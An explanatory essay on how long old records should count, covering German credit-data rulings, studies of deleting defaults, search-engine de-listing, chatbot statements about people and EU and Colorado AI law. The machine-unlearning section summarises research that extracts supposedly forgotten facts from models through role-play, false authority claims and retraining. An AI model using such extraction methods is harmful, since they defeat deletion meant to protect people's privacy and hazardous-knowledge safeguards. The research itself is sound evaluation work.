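Many people in SCHUFA's files have never been insolvent but once paid a bill late, and the entry their creditor reported remained after they had paid. In April 2025 the appeal court in Cologne held that SCHUFA had to delete such entries as soon as the person paid. The judges applied the CJEU's reasoning to Germany's public register of debtors, which removes people early if they prove that they have paid in full.

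The German Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 18 December 2025. It held that businesses' reports of unpaid bills may stay on file longer than comparable data from public registers, according to Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management with landmark data retention* (2026). The CJEU had wanted to stop a private copy from undermining the rule that the public original must be deleted, but there is no public original when a phone company reports an unpaid bill directly to SCHUFA.

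The Federal Court also allowed agencies to use standard periods, provided they consider special circumstances in individual cases. It considered the current version of the industry's code, in force since January 2025, a reasonable compromise in principle. The court sent the case back to Cologne for another decision, as heise online's *Credit data storage* reports. The table shows the periods that result from the two courts' decisions and the code.

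| Entry | Where SCHUFA got it | Usual storage period |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge from insolvency | Public register | 6 months |
| Unpaid bill, later settled | A business | 3 years after payment |
| The same, if paid within 100 days of the report and there are no other negative entries | A business | 18 months after payment |

Someone who eventually paid a €200 phone bill in full can have a negative entry for six times as long as someone a court released from €40,000 of debt. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the insolvent person has usually spent about three years in proceedings first, handing over part of any earnings above a protected minimum. Parliament has also decided that people who complete those proceedings deserve a fresh start, and has made no similar decision about people who pay late.

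Even so, the source of an entry is a poor guide to how long it should count. An old unpaid bill does not become more useful to a bank or less harmful to the customer because a phone company reported it. A better reason for keeping an entry is that it still helps predict default. OLG München, in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 05.08.2025* (2025), accepted that a settled default significantly raises the risk of another one even three years after payment. The court reasoned that taking years to pay even a small bill is evidence about a person's finances after they have paid. Credit agencies make the same argument in a position paper in the Bundestag lobby register, which cites SCHUFA's own calculations. The agencies have an obvious interest in the answer, and one plaintiff complained that SCHUFA had asserted the link without producing any statistics.

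Other courts soon began to follow the Federal Court. The Nuremberg appeal court relied on its decision five days later, in OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 23.12.2025* (2025). But the industry still wants more certainty. In a June 2026 entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), it complains that some courts don't recognise the code and asks parliament to write storage periods for settled defaults into the data protection act. That would at least let elected politicians decide. Under the code, the companies that sell the data propose how long they may sell it, subject to a regulator's approval.

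### Who gains and who pays when data expire

When a lender can no longer see who has defaulted, it has to charge past defaulters and other borrowers similar rates. Suppose 90 borrowers with no past default each have a 4% chance of defaulting, and ten past defaulters each have a 14% chance. A lender that can't tell them apart has to base everyone's rate on the average risk, which is 5%. The past defaulters then pay as if their risk were nine percentage points lower than it is, and the others pay as if theirs were one point higher.

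American data suggest that the amounts of money at stake can be small. Credit agencies there must remove a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on the type. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) examined car loans in records from the credit bureau TransUnion. Removal raised credit scores by 17 points and cut interest rates on new loans by 0.226 percentage points, or about $45 in the first year on a $20,000 loan. Removal also transferred about $19 million a year to people who had been bankrupt, at a cost to society of about $598,000, or roughly three cents for each dollar transferred.

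Most people would probably accept that downside to give debtors a fresh start, but the borrowers it hurts can be poor themselves. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, 21% of its adults, whose unpaid debts came to less than about $5,000 each. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how this changed the predictions lenders could make. Predicted risk fell most for poorer people who had defaulted. It rose most for poorer people who had not, because lenders could no longer see the defaults that had set the two groups apart.

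The effects on work are less clear. Bos, Breza and Liberman, in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, found that an extra year of negative credit data cost Swedes on the margins of the job market about $1,000 in wages, four times as much as the reduction in their credit. In the United States, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that removing a bankruptcy had no effect on employment or earnings. The American entries were much older when they disappeared, so employers may already have stopped caring about them. The same study found that a hidden bankruptcy still predicted trouble with credit but not how somebody would fare at work. That is a reason to restrict which decisions a record may be used for, as well as how long an agency keeps it.

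### Whether people borrow more carefully afterwards

In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), the economist David Musto studied what Americans did after their bankruptcies disappeared from their credit files. He used files from Experian, another credit bureau, on about 44,000 people who had been bankrupt and 20,000 who had not. He compared the tenth year after bankruptcy, when the entry disappeared, with other years. Because the law fixes the date of removal, a sudden change in that year is unlikely to come from a change in the person's life.

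Scores hardly moved for people who already had very poor ones, but people who had recovered to just below the middle of the general population moved ahead of another 19% of that population. Lenders responded quickly. People with better scores gained about one extra bank card for every four people in the tenth year, and nearly one for every two in the eleventh. Average credit limits in the highest-scoring group rose by about $1,800.

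The improvement in scores disappeared within about a year. After eighteen months, scores were lower than one would have predicted from the original scores, which had counted the bankruptcy. These people also had more debt and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concluded that removing the bankruptcy from their records had led lenders to give them too much credit.

His evidence for the immediate jump is stronger than his evidence for the later decline. He measured the jump by comparing former bankrupts with one another, but he measured the decline by comparing them with people who had never been bankrupt and who may have differed from them in ways their scores did not capture. The monthly data he used to time the reversal also covered only 96 people who lost an entry.

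Sweden provides a more direct test of how long to keep data. Until October 2003, its main credit bureau deleted defaults at the end of the calendar year in which they became three years old, so they stayed on file for about three and a half years on average. Then it began deleting each one after exactly three years. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, compared people on either side of the change. Only 263 people in their random sample of 15,683 were useful for the comparison, so they added a much larger sample of pawnshop customers, which provided another 4,619.

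When a person's last default disappeared, loan applications nearly doubled and credit grew steadily. Unlike in Musto's findings, scores stayed better than before for at least two years. The authors suggest the type of entry may explain the difference. Swedish defaults included parking tickets and forgotten bills for as little as 100 kronor (about $13), which reveal much less about a person than a bankruptcy.

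The shorter period had drawbacks too. Lenders began demanding better scores after the government announced the change. Among the pawnshop customers, those whose defaults disappeared from their records sooner were more likely to default again one to two years later. Yet new defaults in the whole population fell slightly, and total lending rose, though lending was already growing quickly and the new law may have contributed little to the increase. Bos and Nakamura conclude only that they cannot rule out that the shorter period was better.

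*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) uses a mathematical model to explain how forgetting defaults could help. Some borrowers in the model are safe and others are risky, and lenders cannot tell which is which. Risky borrowers can make their projects more likely to succeed by working hard, but they would rather avoid the effort. If lenders will soon forget a default, the punishment for failing is lighter, so these borrowers have less reason to work hard the first time. Once a default has been forgotten, they have more reason to work hard, because they again look like everyone else, pay a lower interest rate and have a good reputation to protect, which they would not have if lenders remembered for ever.

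Which effect is larger depends on the borrowers. In the working-paper version of *Bankruptcy*, some forgetting is best if borrowers have strong enough incentives, their average quality is not too low, careless work does not waste too much, and people care enough about the future. The model therefore supports some time limit but can't show whether it should be six months or ten years.

A law is necessary because each lender would gain from looking at an applicant's old defaults, even if borrowers and lenders as a whole would be better off if nobody looked. According to the American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015), more than 90% of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in 2007 limited how long the bureaus could report negative information.

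### Whether deletion reaches the score

A deleted insolvency can leave traces elsewhere in the file. All these studies assume that a lender who loses an entry also loses what it revealed, which was largely true of the scores Musto studied, since they jumped after the deletion. But suppose a court discharges Jonas, a fifty-year-old electrician in Kassel, and SCHUFA deletes the entry after six months. His bank closed his old accounts during the insolvency, so his oldest account is now three years old, which is unusual at his age. The only lender that would finance his van required a short loan at 11% interest. A model with access to these details could learn that middle-aged people with new accounts and expensive loans often default, and give Jonas nearly the score he had before the deletion.

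Such details are proxies, like an employment gap that can reveal a sealed conviction. A credit model is more likely than a hiring model to use them, because hidden bankruptcies still predict credit problems.

A lender may reasonably count some of the later data, such as any payments Jonas misses on the van. But the 11% rate mostly reflects an earlier lender's view of his insolvency, so a score that counts the rate against him repeats that judgment after the insolvency entry is gone. If he has paid the loan on time for two years, his payments are better evidence of his creditworthiness than the rate is.

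Lenders can also use their own records of old debts. Musto pointed out that the American limit applies to credit bureaus, so a bank that lost money in someone's bankruptcy can apparently still refuse that person a card twelve years later. A large bank with many former customers has more of these records than a small one. Swedish lenders, by contrast, are not allowed to store what they see in a credit bureau's file.

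The CJEU's judgment requires SCHUFA to delete the discharge, but the court did not consider what a model might infer from the rest of the file. Testing this would require comparing the scores of people whose discharges were deleted with those of similar people who were never insolvent. SCHUFA can't keep a list of the deleted entries for this test without retaining the information it had to delete. A regulator or university could use court records to make the comparison, under the exception for research, and give SCHUFA only the overall result.

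## The right to be forgotten, from search engines to language models

The rulings against SCHUFA concerned a company's own copy of a public notice. Nine years earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled in a case about Google's links to pages that other organisations had published. In January and March 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. A government ministry had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. By 2010 the debt proceedings were long over, but anyone who searched Google for his name still got links to both pages.

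Costeja González asked the Spanish data protection agency to make the newspaper remove or change the pages and to make Google stop linking to them. The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the information is true and the page stays online lawfully. It reasoned that lawful processing of accurate data can become unlawful over time, as the data stop being necessary. The notices were sixteen years old, which was old enough to justify removing the links unless the Spanish court found a special public interest in them.

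### Why removing a link worked

A search for a name gathers scattered pages into what the CJEU called a "structured overview" of a person. De-listing removes a page from the results for that name but leaves the page itself online. A historian of Spanish property auctions can still find the 1998 notices by searching for auctions or reading the archive, while an employer who searches for an applicant's name will probably miss them. If Martin's local newspaper put its report of his shoplifting fine online, de-listing would make the report about as hard to find as it was on microfilm.

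De-listing was also practical. One request to Google dealt with most searches, so the person didn't have to pursue every website that had copied the page, some of them outside the reach of EU law. And a search engine can restore a link if the person later runs for office.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Google makes the first decision on each request, and the person making it doesn't have to show any harm. The judges also held that privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding the information "as a rule", with exceptions for people in public life. In 2019 the same court decided that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links from its versions for countries outside the EU.

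### Old news about private people

Some people want the archive itself changed. In 1994 a Belgian doctor, known in court as G., caused a crash after drinking that killed two people and injured three. The newspaper *Le Soir* named him in an article on a series of fatal accidents. He received a suspended two-year sentence in 2000 and won rehabilitation in 2006, which cleared his criminal record. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online for free, and by 2012 the article was the first Google result for his name. G. feared that he would lose his job or his patients.

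Belgian courts ordered the newspaper to replace his name with the letter X. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the judges decided by twelve votes to five that the order did not violate the publisher's freedom of expression. They had never before upheld a change to an archived article that a news outlet had published lawfully. They listed seven factors for such cases:

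- the nature of the information, including how serious any offence was;
- the time since the events and since publication in print and online;
- whether the information still has current, historical or scientific interest;
- whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since;
- the harm that continued availability causes;
- how easily people can get into the archive;
- the effect of the change on press freedom.

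Nearly all of these favoured G. He was unknown to the public, no other article had covered the crash, sixteen years had passed before he complained, and his name added nothing to a story about road safety. But the judges also made such requests harder to win than requests for de-listing. The person must substantiate a claim of serious harm, archives should normally stay intact, and courts must prefer the measure that achieves its aim with the least interference with the press. For example, a publisher might add a note about later events or keep the article out of search results for the person's name.

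Judge Carlo Ranzoni, writing for the five dissenters, thought the majority had ignored this last principle. G. was mainly worried about name searches, so de-listing would have helped him without changing the archive. Ranzoni would have allowed changes to the archive only as a last resort. Someone unknown today may become prominent later, and publishers who face many demands to alter articles may agree to them to avoid lawsuits, or leave names out of new articles. The majority was reassured that the printed copy remained unaltered, but many newspapers no longer print. Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* calls the ruling an unnecessary extension of the right to be forgotten, while Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, defends the outcome as a fair balance.

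The dissenters' argument about de-listing is stronger now than it was when G. sued. *Le Soir* had written to Google three times in 2010 and 2011 and, by its own account, got no reply. Since 2014, search engines have had a clear duty to consider de-listing requests. But the argument depends on search engines controlling who finds an article. A company collecting web pages to train a language model can copy the article whether or not Google lists it under G.'s name. Unlike de-listing, replacing the name in the article keeps it out of later training data. A publisher who wants to keep the archive intact could instead block the programs that collect training data, though this works only if the companies respect the block.

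### Three ways a chatbot can produce a statement about someone

The operator of a search engine can find a name in its index and remove a link. A language model has billions of weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. If enough pages connected G. with the crash, the model may be able to complete a sentence about it. But the information is spread over many weights that the model also uses for other text, so the developer has no entry to delete.

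Many chatbots also search the web when they answer. The software sends a query to a search index and adds the text of the pages it gets back to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. De-listing can still work if the chatbot's index leaves the page out, but the software may not search for the words the user typed. If someone asks whether a certain Belgian doctor has ever been in trouble, it could search for doctors convicted after fatal crashes, find the article and match the name. The company would have to check the pages that come back as well as the query.

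In August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026). That law doesn't govern erasure requests, but the classification makes it harder for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to argue that the reasoning in *Google Spain* is irrelevant to its product.

A model can also invent a statement about a person, because it produces likely text even when it has learned nothing about them. The table shows why no single remedy can deal with all three cases.

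| Source of the statement | What could stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Retraining, unlearning or a filter on answers | Other companies' models may hold the same fact |
| A web page fetched for the answer | Leaving the page out of searches about the person | A differently worded search may find it |
| Invention | Training the model to admit ignorance, or a filter | The model may invent something else |

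### False statements and outdated ones

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been in the public eye or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, tried to kill a third and gone to prison for 21 years. He had done none of this, but he has three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the answer set the story, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," Holmen said in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

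The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken its duty to keep personal data accurate. It wanted the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output about Holmen and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him. OpenAI had added web search by then, and noyb accepted that this might make a repeat less likely. But the group objected that the false information might remain in the system even if users no longer saw it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025).

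The complaint had moved to the Irish regulator by June 2025, according to noyb's case log, and was still there in October 2026. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen thinks that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen should easily qualify as personal data under that test, since it read like a news report and used his full name.

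Deleting old records would not help Holmen. The model had apparently combined a few true details with a crime that never happened, so OpenAI's training data probably contained no page accusing him. He needs the chatbot to find correct information or respond that it has none.

Martin has the opposite problem, because a chatbot that reports his 1984 conviction is accurate. The duty of accuracy might require it to add that the offence no longer exists, but he would prefer it not to mention the conviction at all. He has to argue for that as Costeja González did, by saying the information is too old to be relevant. Better web search therefore helps Holmen but may harm Martin, since a more thorough search is more likely to find the punishment book, the conviction and the fine.

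### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

Exact methods achieve this by planning for deletion before training starts. In the best-known one, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers by vote. If a million records are split into 20 parts of 50,000 and someone asks for erasure, the developer removes that person's record and retrains only the model that learned from it. Saving copies of each model during training makes this faster, because the developer can restart from the last copy made before the record was used.

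Splitting the data among 20 models avoids less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the models on average. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes it less accurate. This loss of accuracy would be severe for large language models, because their abilities depend on a single model learning from an enormous amount of text. A person's name may also appear in hundreds of copied pages, and the developer would have to find them all.

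Approximate methods adjust the weights of a finished model instead. Training normally makes the correct next words more probable, and the simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, reverses this process to make unwanted words less probable. It changes the weights just as strongly however improbable those words have already become, so it can damage everything else the model has learned.

A later method, negative preference optimisation, pushes less strongly against an unwanted answer as that answer becomes less likely. In its simplest setting, the strength of the push is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was. Other methods scramble the model's internal patterns for the unwanted topic while keeping those for other topics steady.

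One method in this family rewards the model for giving a plausible alternative to the unwanted answer. This prevents gibberish but is unsuitable for facts about real people. A model trained to replace Martin's shoplifting fine with something plausible might falsely accuse him of something else, as happened to Holmen. It would be safer to train the model to say that it has no information.

The third approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and controls what users see. Developers can add instructions to the model's input, or run a separate program that blocks certain answers. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter is quick and cheap to set up, but it also blocks harmless answers, affects other people with the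 same name, and may make users suspicious.

Narrower filters are harder to build. When a public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth, the company replied that it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that his complaint to the Austrian regulator was still undecided more than two years later.

### Whether unlearned facts come back

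Early tests of unlearning mostly asked the model about the deleted material directly and counted a failure to answer as success. Recent studies try harder to get the material back. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a standard set of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers about their life. They then used four methods that adjust the model's weights to make it forget two of the authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 on the usual measure, where higher values mean the model behaves more like one that never learned about those two.

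The researchers then had a second model write prompts to extract the answers, and rewrite any that failed. Its techniques included role-play, false claims of authority, multiple-choice questions and half-finished sentences. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses revealed at least part of the answer, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning. Simply asking the questions in seven other languages produced only 2.95% leakage.

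These figures don't mean that three-quarters of the facts survived intact. A response counted as a leak if an automated judge scored it above 0.2, and when people checked ten responses, they agreed with the judge on only seven. A model never trained on the authors could also guess some answers, especially multiple-choice ones. But the small drop from 87.5% suggests that the methods had mostly trained the model not to answer ordinary questions. Gupta and colleagues also tested two methods that work through the model's input. These failed even on the usual measure when the number of authors to forget rose.

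Other studies retrain the model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) did this with models that had unlearned hazardous scientific knowledge. Models recovered the most knowledge after the unlearning methods that had looked most successful. In the two worst cases, both on the same model, unlearning had reduced accuracy to near chance, and retraining raised it by 27 and 28 percentage points. In another case, unlearning had badly damaged the model's general abilities and retraining mainly repaired them, so the rise in its score was not evidence of hidden knowledge.

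The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined test of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.22 to 0.83 for older methods. It too did worse after retraining, but the retraining used the facts the model was supposed to have forgotten, so the model may partly have learned them again.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides better evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning. A few samples of the forgotten material, or of related material, restored the knowledge completely, but unrelated samples did not. Attacks aimed at a model's knowledge of biology also restored its knowledge of cybersecurity, which it could hardly have learned from biology. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress. It found that an added step consistently reduced how much a model relearned, even compared with models that had initially forgotten equally well.

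How much this matters to someone like G. depends on who has the model's weights. An ordinary user of ChatGPT can try clever prompts but cannot retrain the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose developer has published the weights, and the developer can't recall copies people have downloaded. But few people would go to such trouble to learn about an old car crash. An employer who asks a chatbot one question about a job applicant is a much more common threat, and even imperfect unlearning may be enough against that employer.

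### What European regulators require

Whether people can demand erasure from a model depends partly on whether it contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models contain none, and that people could therefore make requests only about a system's inputs and outputs. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected this as a general rule.

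The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if somebody is very unlikely to be able to extract data about the people in the training set, and queries are very unlikely to produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a developer could not rely on tests like the older ones, which used only ordinary questions. In November 2025 a Munich court took a similar view in copyright law, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce.

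The EDPB also considered models whose developers had used personal data unlawfully. If the data remain in the model, regulators decide case by case whether running it is also unlawful, and another company that uses the model should check how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, EU data protection law no longer applies to running it, despite the earlier breach. Companies therefore have a strong reason to develop effective unlearning methods, but also a reason to exaggerate how well those methods work.

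Regulators can impose fines, temporarily limit the processing or order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. In extreme cases the order could cover the whole model. But the Irish regulator did not ask the EDPB how a developer should carry out one person's request for erasure. In March 2025 the board announced that 32 authorities would examine how organisations in all sectors, not only AI, handle such requests.

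The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the data protection regulation to confirm that companies can have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and run AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Member states were still negotiating in September 2026, when noyb's *AI* described a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the talks. The group opposes the changes and believes the Irish text would put AI companies' profits ahead of people's fundamental rights.

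### Barring the use of a fact the model still holds

The Commission's proposal would allow for cases where developers cannot delete what a model has learned. A company that found sensitive data in a model, such as data about someone's health or sex life, would have to remove them. But if removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to stop the model from using the data in its answers or disclosing them to others. If Martin lived in the EU, these rules would cover his 1984 conviction, which reveals his sexual orientation, but not his shoplifting fine.

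British law already treats people in much the same way. An employer who read about Martin's fine in 1986 has had to disregard it since the conviction became spent, even if they still remember it. The law could require the same of a company that uses a language model.

However, a fact kept out of a model's answers can still affect its decisions. Suppose the letting agent asks a language model to rate applicants from 1 to 10. Even if a filter removed every mention of Martin's convictions from the model's answers, the model might still give him a 4 because of them. The agent would see a low rating and an explanation about income or references.

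The company could test for this by submitting Martin's application many times, sometimes under his own name and sometimes under invented names that suggest the same age and background. If his own name consistently lowered the rating, the model would be using something it had learned about him or about someone who shares his name. The company could then remove applicants' names before the model reads their applications, which would stop it from connecting Martin with his past unless his address or work history identified him.

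## What AI law says about old data, and a proposed right to time limits

The letting agent's software company could remove Martin's name from his application, but only if it chose to. A law could instead require it to ignore anything about him older than, say, ten years. The EU's AI Act contains no such limit, and Colorado's new law on automated decisions doesn't seem to either. But some of the AI Act's rules could restrict the use of old records indirectly. Britain has no equivalent of the Act, so suppose Martin is looking for a flat in Dublin.

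### The ban on social scoring

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over "a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Companies as well as governments must comply.

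The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest that the phrase about time excludes a one-off rating that uses data from a single, very specific context. The phrase therefore requires the data to span some period but does not limit how old they can be. A program that labels one tweet from 2012 as offensive might escape the ban, while a profile built from seven years of posts could fall under it.

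Under the guidelines, data come from an unrelated context if they have no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a welfare agency might look for fraud using claimants' behaviour on social media, or a life insurer might set its prices using customers' spending data from a bank. The ban still applies if a company buys the score from someone else, or has an employee consider other facts too, as long as the score plays a large enough part in the decision. An example of disproportionate treatment in the guidelines is a town that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

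The punishment book from Martin's school seems to be unrelated data, since how a teacher disciplined boys in 1980 has no obvious bearing on whether Martin will pay his rent. The shoplifting fine is less clear, because the agent could say that honesty matters in a tenant. Martin would then have to argue that refusing him a home is disproportionate to a petty theft forty years ago. The guidelines set the severity of the treatment against the gravity of the behaviour and allow for all relevant circumstances, so a court could count the forty years in his favour, but nothing specifically requires it to. The guidelines are also non-binding, as the European Commission acknowledges, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

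The ban does not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. Banks may score customers on their finances, and police may combine data from several areas of someone's life, if the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate. The guidelines even allow officials to consider a refugee's behaviour in a camp when they later decide on resettlement or employment. None of these exceptions depends on how old the data are.

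### Predicting crime from a profile

The Act also bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to predict whether somebody will commit a crime. Under its recitals, people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The Commission's example of a banned system predicts terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission also thinks the ban is likely to cover a police tool that rates children partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends. The Chicago researchers' six-factor model, which used facts such as sex, self-control and family poverty, would probably also be unlawful if a police force used it.

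The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A system may fall outside the ban if it also relies on something real and substantial, especially verifiable facts already established. Tools that consider past criminal behaviour seem to count as "high-risk" under the Act, which allows them subject to extra duties. A police force therefore couldn't rate Martin as dangerous just because of his address, but it could apparently count his 1984 conviction. The ban may even encourage developers to add old convictions, because recorded conduct could help make a tool lawful.

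### Data quality and explanations

The high-risk category includes AI systems used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and immigration. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to build and test these systems with data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must consider why any personal data were originally collected and what the data are supposed to measure. The data must also suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used.

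That list doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably apply it to old data. Arrest records of Chicagoans born in the early 1980s don't represent today's teenagers, and a count of arrests from before a country legalised cannabis no longer measures what it used to. These duties are well suited to addressing cohort bias.

The Act's data standards do much less for someone with an old record, because they apply to the data that developers use to build and test a system. A model trained on excellent recent data can still count a fine from 1986 against someone. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to supply relevant input data where they control it, but this rule doesn't mention age either. The Act does set a deadline for sensitive data that developers use to test for bias, which they must delete once they have corrected the bias or the retention period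 ends, whichever comes first.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people also have a right to ask for an explanation if an organisation relied on a high-risk system's output for a decision that seriously affected them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could reveal that an old conviction had counted against an applicant, though the article doesn't explicitly require the organisation to give the date of each record it used.

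The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have little practical effect because data protection law already contains a similar one.

### When the duties begin

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the chapter containing the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems. Because the rules defining those systems don't apply until December 2027, it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

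Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that starts using a scoring system in early 2027 could therefore keep it indefinitely, without significant design changes, and never have to meet the data quality duties. The exemption covers some of the systems most in need of an update and gives companies a reason not to redesign them.

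The 2026 regulation also gives companies a limitation period. The AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems for the European Commission, generally has five years from the end of a breach of the Act to fine the company responsible. The people a company scores have no similar limit on how long their records count.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

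Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Particle's *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* (2026) lists the areas covered as employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. Companies must tell people they use such a tool and explain decisions that go against them. People can also have data corrected and ask for meaningful human review, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes.

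If Denise, the woman with the 2016 shoplifting conviction, applied for a job in Denver, she could use the right to correction to fix a false match with someone else's record. The right would not obviously help her with her own conviction, because that record is accurate. Human review might help more, since a person could notice that the conviction was ten years old and irrelevant to the job. But a reviewer who thought it mattered could reject her again.

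DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new AI law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the AI law no longer specifically requires a company to check whether, for example, its use of old convictions excludes more black applicants than white ones.

### Which cases the European rules would reach

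The table shows how the AI Act might apply if similar cases arose in the EU after December 2027.

| Case | Rules that could help | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed offence in tenant screening | Social scoring ban | Most high-risk duties, because the list does not include private tenant screening |
| Old posts in visa or job decisions | High-risk duties; possibly the social scoring ban | How far back a search may go |
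| Old research papers | Few, because the software compares text and images, not people | Sanctions for old work |
| Welfare debts from averaged earnings | Probably none, because arithmetic with fixed rules is not AI under the Act | The whole calculation |
| Old convictions in hiring | High-risk duties, if AI ranks applicants | An ordinary database search |
| Risk scores from an earlier generation | Data quality duties; a ban if the tool uses only personal traits | Tools already in public use, until August 2030 |
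| Discharged debts in credit scores | Data quality duties and an explanation | How long the entry counts |
| A chatbot's statements about someone's past | High-risk duties, if an employer uses the chatbot to assess applicants | Casual questions about a person |

The Act is most useful against bad training data and irrelevant information, and much less useful when a record is accurate and relevant but very old. In the SCHUFA case, data protection law did more by making the company delete the entry after six months.

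### A right to remain unfinished

In *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026) ask how long a past act should influence judgments about a person who may have changed, even if the record is accurate, lawfully kept and fairly processed. They propose a "right to remain unfinished", under which no record, profile or computer model could be treated as conclusive about who somebody is or might become.

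Part of the argument comes from the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, published in 1807 by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In one passage, a wrongdoer confesses to someone who has been judging them, inviting the judge to admit to being flawed too. The judge refuses, and Hegel calls this refusal the "hard heart". He considers the judge a hypocrite, because judging is also an act and comes from a partial point of view. When the judge gives up the claim to purity, the two can be reconciled. The wrongdoer is still responsible for the act, but the judge no longer treats it as the whole truth about the person.

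The rest of the argument comes from *The Human Condition* (1958) by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. Nobody can undo what they have done or fully control its effects. Without forgiveness, Arendt thought, a person's capacity to act would be "confined to one single deed" from which they could never recover. Revenge continues the chain of reactions the deed began, whereas forgiveness lets people start something new. Arendt saw punishment as an alternative to forgiveness rather than its opposite, since both can end a matter. She also thought some offences could be neither forgiven nor punished.

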